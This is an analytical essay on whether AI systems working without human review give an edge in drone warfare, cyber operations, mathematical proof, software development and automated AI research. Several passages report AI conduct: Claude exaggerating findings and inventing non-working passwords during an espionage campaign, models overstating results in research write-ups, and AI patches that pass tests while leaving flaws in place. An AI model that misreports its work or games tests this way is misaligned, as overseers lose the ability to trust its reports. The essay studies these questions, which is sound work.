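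Only about 10% of Ukraine's strike drones reach their targets in Russia, according to findings from the British research institute RUSI reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Faster decisions can't help the drones that Russian defenses have already shot down.

It is harder to judge whether such weapons can win ground. According to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 by AI-guided drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres, and Russia suffered its first net loss of territory in years that same month. This is the best sign so far that an advantage in one narrow task can affect a whole front. But the timing doesn't show that the strikes caused the loss, because Ukraine was also using short-range drones in huge numbers and had learned to counter Russian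 infiltration.

Stopping an advance is easier than taking and holding a position. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones, all remotely controlled, and no infantry. The machines destroyed the Russian positions, but those still working then returned behind Ukrainian lines, so someone still had to occupy the ground.

Machine speed matters even less for deterrence, which depends on what the other side believes. The Lowy Institute article retells a thought experiment by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in which American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry weapons that automatically fire on any ship that crosses the line. Such a threat might deter better than a human captain who could lose their nerve. But Soviet leaders would have had to believe that the weapons would fire without human approval, and they might have thought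 the Americans were bluffing.

### Would the faster army win outright?

Some military thinkers expect speed to decide the whole war. Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, uses the word "hyperwar" for fighting in which the advantage goes to the side that can process information, command its forces and strike faster and on a larger scale. The gains could compound, because if the faster side destroys radars and command posts first, its opponent sees less, reacts more slowly and loses still more. Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, has predicted largely autonomous war by 2027. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has similarly warned that AI could take the lead in combat decisions that year.

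Others expect the gains to stay local. Ramos argues that ground combat among civilians requires judging people's intentions, which more data will not enable AI to do. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. AI will probably not always fail at this, given how many supposedly human tasks it has taken over. Commanders can make the same mistake, and Ramos describes approving fire that wounded two fellow Rangers although every report had agreed. Doubts about the technology have also become outdated quickly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* appeared in June 2025, and within about a year AI-guided drones were hitting Russian supply lines every day.

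The stronger reason to expect local gains is that speed cannot replace everything an army needs. Even in making the case for hyperwar, Kasapoglu calls for industrial capacity, resistance to jamming, and institutions that can adapt. A faster army also needs computers, which sit in buildings that an enemy can hit. Early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

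The faster side would have to win before its rival caught up, and in Ukraine rivals have caught up quickly. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, though encryption slows the copying of software. A rival with equally good AI could catch up just by changing the settings on weapons it already had. The faster side would therefore need to do lasting damage in the first days or weeks, using munitions already in stock when the war began.

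## Does full autonomy win in cyber attack and defence?

Someone attacking a computer network needs little more than computers and a way in, whereas a faster army still needs missiles and factories. The way in is often a stolen password or a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets people do things the program should not allow. An attacker who finds a vulnerability can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The software's developers respond with a patch, a correction that every user has to install.

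Running many copies of an AI helps in cyber attack and defence because the search for vulnerabilities is easy to divide. A thousand copies can each read a different part of a program without waiting for the others. Speed also helps, because the damage from a break-in depends on whether defenders stop the intruder from reaching anything valuable in time. AI has quickly become good at finding vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models went from finding under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

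### Agents against student hackers

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university contest in which teams break into practice systems and earn points for each hidden code they recover. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges, worth 7,700 points in total, so that nobody could look up the solutions. Alongside the human teams, the researchers ran four autonomous agents, each with three different Claude models. The best combination of agent and model scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours, roughly a fifth of the time the teams took, and cost less than $100 in computing.

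This is close to a comparison between a defector and its rivals, because 41 of the 95 competitors could use the same models through a chat assistant. These players often held the AI back by giving vague instructions or leaving out an error message that the model needed, whereas the agents wrote their own instructions and received error messages directly. But most of the 41 were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest, so professionals would probably have held the AI back less.

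Autonomy alone did not make an agent effective. With the same model, the best agent solved 12 challenges and the worst solved three, largely because its tools were more limited. With a much weaker model, the best agent's score fell to 1,100.

A little human steering then lifted the best agent to first place. Its developers reran it on the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching who could step in. It solved two of them, raising its score to 5,700. On one of these, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. The person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. The agent also had extra time on this second try, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that a rival who steps in only when the AI is stuck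 can beat a defector who never does.

### What the operators of automated break-ins still do

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

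In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Skipping the review would have made this stage at most 17% faster, by saving ten minutes on an hour's work. The wait could be much longer if the operator was asleep, but a group can work in shifts. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour run could handle 24 runs at once.

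The operators also had to check Claude's work because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though models have improved a lot since then.

By 2026 much smaller groups were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

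- A Russian-linked espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected its tools, its AI agents replaced them, so each new detection gave defenders less of a respite.
- A Chinese-speaking group, at least two of them undergraduates, had AI look for new vulnerabilities around the clock. One automated search turned up more than a dozen possible ones in a month.
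- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

In most of these operations, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, and none of the groups used Anthropic's most capable models. The attacks depended on AI that could work for hours between human decisions, and keeping those few decisions put the attackers at little disadvantage. Anthropic picked the most notable cases it caught, and it can see only the use of its own models, so attacks with less human involvement may exist elsewhere.

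### Stopping an intruder

During a three-hour break-in, someone on duty has plenty of time to approve suspending a stolen account, but someone who reads the alert the next morning is too late. A defender could instead authorise software in advance to suspend any account that behaves suspiciously. A false alarm would lock an employee out for a few minutes, which most firms would accept. With such rules, defenders who keep people in charge can contain most break-ins about as quickly as a defector.

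The choice is harder when the response itself could do serious damage. Disconnecting a hospital's records during surgery, for example, might harm more patients than the intruder would. Letting AI decide would save minutes, which might stop the theft, but it would also risk shutting down the hospital over a false alarm.

### From 37,966 findings to 629 patches

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses its models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the part of this work that covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 2 November they stood as follows:

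| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the developers | 629 |

The security firm VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, where it counted 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to developers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 findings in the two months to November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

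Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the counts of fixes differ because the lower one covers only ledger entries marked "fixed", while the higher one includes every patch developers have released. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But even the higher count is only one patch for every eight reports.

The first delay is human review. In October Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" findings. By November it had sent developers 3,225 reports without an outside check, in some cases because the developers had asked for every finding.

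Skipping the review left developers to check the findings themselves. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search in which each finding is checked before it is reported, and developers have fixed the problems described in 80% of its 120 reports. Such a small project can choose its cases more carefully, but its record suggests that human checking can speed up repairs even though it slows reporting.

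### From a patch to a protected computer

Writing a patch is harder to automate than finding the vulnerability, because the patch has to close every route to the weakness without breaking anything else. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing patches for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Both models had low success rates, often closing only some of the routes or writing code that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The paper concluded that highly automated patching is currently more likely to change how a program behaves, hide vulnerabilities or add new ones than to fix the known ones. Six difficult cases can't show how well AI handles routine repairs, and both companies have since released better models. But a defector that removed the engineers from this work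 in mid-2026 would have patched faster and probably made its software worse.

Users then have to install the patch. Many test it first because a botched update can do as much damage as an attack, as happened at Knight Capital. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to research by the credit rating agency Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

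Attackers are much quicker. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a vulnerability's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers moved even faster against OpenEMR, a health records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). In November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of vulnerabilities in OpenEMR and set up decoy copies of it in seven countries. Attackers were exploiting five of the vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

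The Cipher Brief's article argues that human review can make patches arrive too late. It cites a tracker that puts the average time from disclosure to first exploit at a year in about 2021 and less than a day in 2026. The article is right that waiting a week for approval is dangerous for a system that faces the internet, but a reviewer seldom needs that long. An organisation can approve a policy of installing security updates at once, as many people do on their phones, and have software test each update and reverse it if something breaks. This gives it most of the defector's speed. Where a faulty update could injure someone, as with medical equipment, the organisation may still want engineers to test each one, which would give the defector a real lead in speed.

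### Does slow repair favour attackers?

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Published vulnerabilities grew by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities grew by only 37%, according to figures from Cisco's security unit Talos (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

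These figures suggest that attackers exploit a smaller share of vulnerabilities than before, but a larger number. Greig (2026) reports that Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

All these figures are uncertain. The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not report exploited vulnerabilities as a share of recorded ones, because the recorded total also rises when more organisations gain the right to register vulnerabilities. Official catalogues also miss some attacks. None of the OpenEMR vulnerabilities was in the US catalogue when Baines wrote, although VulnCheck's decoys had recorded more than 1,000 attacks.

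Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers exploiting vulnerabilities that already have patches, and less to new discoveries. A published patch helps everyone who installs it, but attackers can also study it to find the vulnerability. As AI gets faster at turning patches into exploits, users who are slow to update are in more danger.

Attackers also need only one way in. Suppose a company uses 100 programs and has a 95% chance of patching each one in time. If the chances are independent, the company has less than a 1% chance of patching all 100 in time. Raising the chance for each program to 99.9% would raise the overall chance to about 90%. Mistakes also do less harm to attackers, who can usually try again after a failed exploit, while a failed patch can stop a business from working. Attackers can therefore safely remove people sooner than defenders can.

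On the other hand, most vulnerabilities never become useful to attackers. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 vulnerabilities covered by Microsoft's October 2026 release. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people who look for vulnerabilities more than those who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Defenders can also search their own code for vulnerabilities before releasing it, and a good patch lasts. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. Attackers probably have the advantage for now, especially over organisations that rarely update their systems, but they could lose much of it if defenders can fix vulnerabilities as fast as they are found.

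### Weaknesses in the mathematics itself

Some weaknesses take much longer to remove than a software mistake. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Correcting a few lines of code won't remove weaknesses in the mathematics, so users have to switch to other methods.

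OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they found pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no sudden collapse is coming. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that both companies still urged a faster switch to the new standards and restricted access to their findings.

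The discoveries came within a few months of testing, but replacing the cryptography will take far longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Even companies with some of the strongest AI in the world may therefore need half a year to switch systems they fully control. Other organisations depend on suppliers and customers, because a connection can use a new method only if both ends support it. Bank cards, cars and factory equipment can also stay in use for many years without an update. If the weaknesses make it possible to decrypt messages, switching may come too late to protect those that someone has already recorded.

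The statement does not reveal how much of the work the models did alone. People set up the tests, informed the US government and decided what to publish. A few days spent on these decisions matter little when replacement takes years. An attacker who made the same discovery could exploit it throughout that time, even with a person approving every use. The advantage would come from having strong enough AI before others did, and might not stay exclusive for long, since two companies found weaknesses independently.

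## What does a vast supply of AI labour win in mathematics and software?

AI matters in mathematics and software because it raises labour scale, the amount of skilled work an actor can do at once. A company with one capable AI mathematician can run thousands of copies of it the same day, if it can pay for the computing. Reaction time hardly matters in mathematics or in most software work. A problem that has been open for ninety years can wait an hour for someone to approve the next step, and so can most new software features.

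The extra workers help only if a person or program can tell their good work from their bad. Suppose one attempt in a thousand at a hard problem succeeds. Ten thousand independent attempts would then almost certainly include a success. But a specialist who needs a day to check each attempt would read about a thousand of them before finding a correct one, which is four years' work. A program that needs a minute for each would find one in about 17 hours. Copies of one model may all fail at the same step, so adding workers probably helps less than this calculation suggests.

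### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

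OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof. The agents could run code and message one another, and they finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of work for one person. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

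Nobody could have approved each step, because the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in). A person would need roughly 3,500 working years to read that much.

But people still directed the work. They chose the problems, and told some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI's staff moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems and gave them the solution. They also used another AI program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. These few decisions cannot have slowed the agents much, and they probably helped. A defector would have had to leave these decisions to the AI. It might have made them just as well, but this run doesn't test that.

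In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the flow can break down even with no outside force, as Terence Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). People working with AI went beyond what the 10,000 agents had proved, though the comparison is imperfect because they had ten more weeks and could read OpenAI's proof.

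OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, needed less human direction. It contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 given to an internal model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole batch cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. These costs are low enough that an actor can afford to run the model on many problems even if it fails on nine out of ten.

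A rival that has a person choose every problem would lose very little here. If choosing and wording a problem took ten minutes, 17 people could prepare all 4,000 in a week.

### How a program replaces the referee

Checking the proofs by hand would take much longer. Mathematicians normally accept a proof after other specialists have read it, and a specialist who spent two weeks on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about 28 years. OpenAI tried its AI on ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

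A proof checker removes most of this work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. The proof's author writes out the theorem and every step of the argument, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems already proved. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it. Anyone can run it again, so mathematicians did not have to take OpenAI's word for the Navier–Stokes result.

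Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be slow human work, but AI now does this too. GPT-6 Astra translated and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Kevin Buzzard had been formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, but he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that one of Anthropic's internal models finished first. Rivals can get the same help. Any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026).

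About 45% of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the others within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on its construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Lean's checker would have rejected the step with the sign error.

People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The example is about natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew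 only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume it did.

This check is usually far shorter than reading the proof. The statement of one major October result is nine lines of code, while its paper is 199 pages long. The exceptions are theorems about objects that Lean's trusted library does not yet define. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof covers thousands of pages. The Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a badly run rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

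With a proof checker, people only need to choose a problem and read its statement. A rival that keeps people in these two steps can use nearly as much AI labour as a defector. It would fall far behind only if it also had people read every proof.

### Is the theorem worth having?

Lean can verify that a theorem is true, but not that it is important. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster will leave no time to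 discuss and simplify the ideas behind them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. Some human proofs are already too long for any one mathematician to absorb, and groups of them could interpret an AI's work in the same way.

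If the goal is human understanding, a defector cannot reach it by removing the humans. But a competitor might only want to use the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood the ideas. The alternative, Aaronson added, is to have AI understand and apply the ideas as well. A defector that did so could move from theorem to application without waiting for people to understand the ideas.

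There are early signs that AI can build on its own results. One paper in the October release is about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, and its proof depends on two other results from the same release. But the sign error spread to two more papers in the same way, so a defector that builds on unchecked results also risks building on mistakes.

People may also still be better than AI at choosing what to work on. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists finding questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" among the remaining human strengths. This strength may fade, but for now a defector that let AI set its whole research agenda might prove more theorems overall but fewer important ones.

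A lead in mathematics is also hard to keep, because getting credit for a proof requires publishing it, which makes it available to every rival. The main exceptions are results with a direct use, such as a way to break a code.

### Code that passes its tests

Software has no equally complete checker. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected result. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a programmer might test ten. Engineers can write proofs about programs too, but someone first has to state exactly what the program should do. The grocer's ordering system could pass every test for arithmetic and still order ice cream for a week of snow if nobody had tested for that. Some AI-written security patches have failed in a similar way.

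A maintainer, the person who decides which changes to merge into a project, considers not only whether the code passes its tests but also whether other programmers will understand it and whether the project needs it. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If a defector merged every change in such a test, a maintainer would have refused about half of them. Everyday changes may be easier than those in the test, and a maintainer can refuse code that works.

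AI has still greatly increased the amount of code written. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to the company's securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Anthropic has kept its engineers, who increasingly direct and review the work, so the gain comes from augmentation and a rival could have it too. Business customers who stopped approving each of Claude Code's actions shipped about 25% more changes. The two figures measure different things at different companies, but they suggest that using the AI produces most of the gain and that removing approvals adds much less.

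Writing 45 times as much code also doesn't produce 45 times as much useful software, since a longer program isn't necessarily better. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and can review 400 lines an hour. Reviewing 45 times that daily output, or 4,500 lines, would take more than 11 hours a day, so the engineer would have to skip some of it or rely on AI to review it. When people don't skip the review, queues form, as in Project Glasswing, where reports came in faster than developers could fix the problems they described.

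### A hundred times the output, the same checkers

Suppose a firm's AI writes ten changes a week, half of them good, and a new system raises this to 1,000, still half of them good. The firm keeps its existing checker, which is either an automatic checker or a human reviewer. The automatic checker takes five minutes per change and runs day and night, so it can handle about 2,000 a week. The human reviewer takes two hours per change and can handle 20 in a 40-hour week. For simplicity, assume both always judge correctly.

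| Each week | Before, with either checker | After, automatic checker | After, human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes written | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes checked | 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Good changes released | 5 | 500 | 10 |
| Changes added to the queue | 0 | 0 | 980 |

Useful output rises a hundredfold with the automatic checker, and removing people would add nothing because no work is waiting for them. With the human reviewer, useful output only doubles, and about 51,000 changes are waiting for review after a year.

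The firm could hire more reviewers. It would need 50, and at $100 an hour they would cost $200,000 a week. If a good change is worth $1,000, the 500 good ones bring in $500,000, so the reviewers are worth paying for. A defector that skips review saves the $200,000 but also releases 500 faulty changes. It does better than the firm that pays for review only if the average fault costs less than $400.

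This threshold rises quickly as the AI improves. If 99% of changes are good, the defector releases only ten faulty ones a week and comes out ahead unless the average fault costs more than $20,000. A misplaced button on a website costs far less than that, but a fault that sends bank payments to the wrong accounts could cost far more. The firm may also be unable to find 50 people who know its program well enough to review it, and the defector's lead in output would then be much larger.

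But the rival could keep its reviewers for the payments and release the website changes unchecked. It would then fall behind only where it had people review harmless changes.

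## Would removing humans from AI research itself give a runaway lead?

AI research produces the next AI, which can do more of the research and do it faster. Other work done by AI, such as proving a theorem or writing an insurance program, does not usually improve the AI. A company that gained a small lead by removing people from its AI research could use its better AI to extend that lead, which might become decisive, at least in AI itself.

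*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. It focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that get more out of the same chips. A company can use better software almost immediately, while new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

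### A loop that speeds up or fades

Suppose a company's research is done entirely by AI researchers, and its chips can run 1,000 of them. After a year they have made their software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run 2,000. The next doubling is harder because the easiest improvements are gone. If it takes 1.5 times as much work as the first, 2,000 researchers finish it in nine months. If it takes three times as much, they need 18 months.

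| Doubling | AI researchers | Time if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | Time if each takes 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 2,000 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 4,000 | 7 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 8,000 | 5 months | 40 months |

Removing people starts the same loop in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each further improvement. The returns parameter, r, measures this balance as the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. In the table, r is about 1.7 in the accelerating case and 0.6 in the fading one. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate.

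Chan and colleagues use a formula that is common in the economics of innovation:

speed of progress = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software quality, E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps, β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β).

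Nobody has measured r directly for fully automated AI research. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which have central values from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of these areas, the 90% range extends below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

All these estimates come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates of r too high. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

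### How much of the research AI already does

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

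If a project consisted of five two-to-four-hour tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, AI agents working alone would complete the project about 2% of the time. They could retry a failed task, but only if they noticed the failure. A defector that removed its human researchers today would therefore probably slow its research.

An earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes what people at OpenAI still do. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. They also set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

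Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from about 1% in March. Tadepalli explains that the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each. People still supervised the work at a high level. Both companies' figures therefore show AI quickly taking on more of the work, with people still involved.

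Evidence on research judgement, the ability to choose what to try, is mixed. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

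Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested models on a harder problem, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

The two studies tested different models, but the difference in their tasks probably matters more. In TasteVal, the model had to find an efficient way through a given problem, while Epoch AI's test required an original idea. A defector might therefore be able to safely let AI choose the next experiment well before it could safely let AI search for new methods.

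### Chips, training runs, judgement and data

AI agents that do research need computing power both to think and to test their ideas, so a company with a fixed number of chips has less left for experiments when it runs more agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. The agents' own share is growing fast. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, while the heaviest users reached $23,000.

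The answer depends mainly on whether experiments must grow along with the models. If ideas that work on small models reliably work on large ones, AI researchers can test many ideas with little computing. Researchers can already predict some large-model results from small experiments. But small experiments can understate an idea's value. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of training computing and fairly small ones with little. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if the computing needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs.

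A shortage of chips limits the defector as much as its rivals. It also makes it more important to choose experiments well, and a model 2.3 times as efficient as an expert needs 43% of the computing power to get the same result. But a rival can have the same model propose experiments and a person approve them. An hour for approval adds just over 1% to the length of a three-day experiment.

Training runs can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these methods can reduce the delay.

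The tasks that AI does badly could also stop the loop after some early gains, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total computing from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. Code that already gets 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double in speed.

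After 2028, the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts instead, because a computer can check the results. Fields such as biology depend more on slow or costly feedback from the real world. AI could therefore become much better at AI research while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check. In that case, a runaway lead in AI research might remain a niche advantage for some time.

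### Tenfold in a year and a half, or not at all

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could become if AI did all the research and neither computing nor data held it back. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long better software now takes to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. The time for nine doublings is then:

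4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising because extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and nearly four years if it were 0.5.

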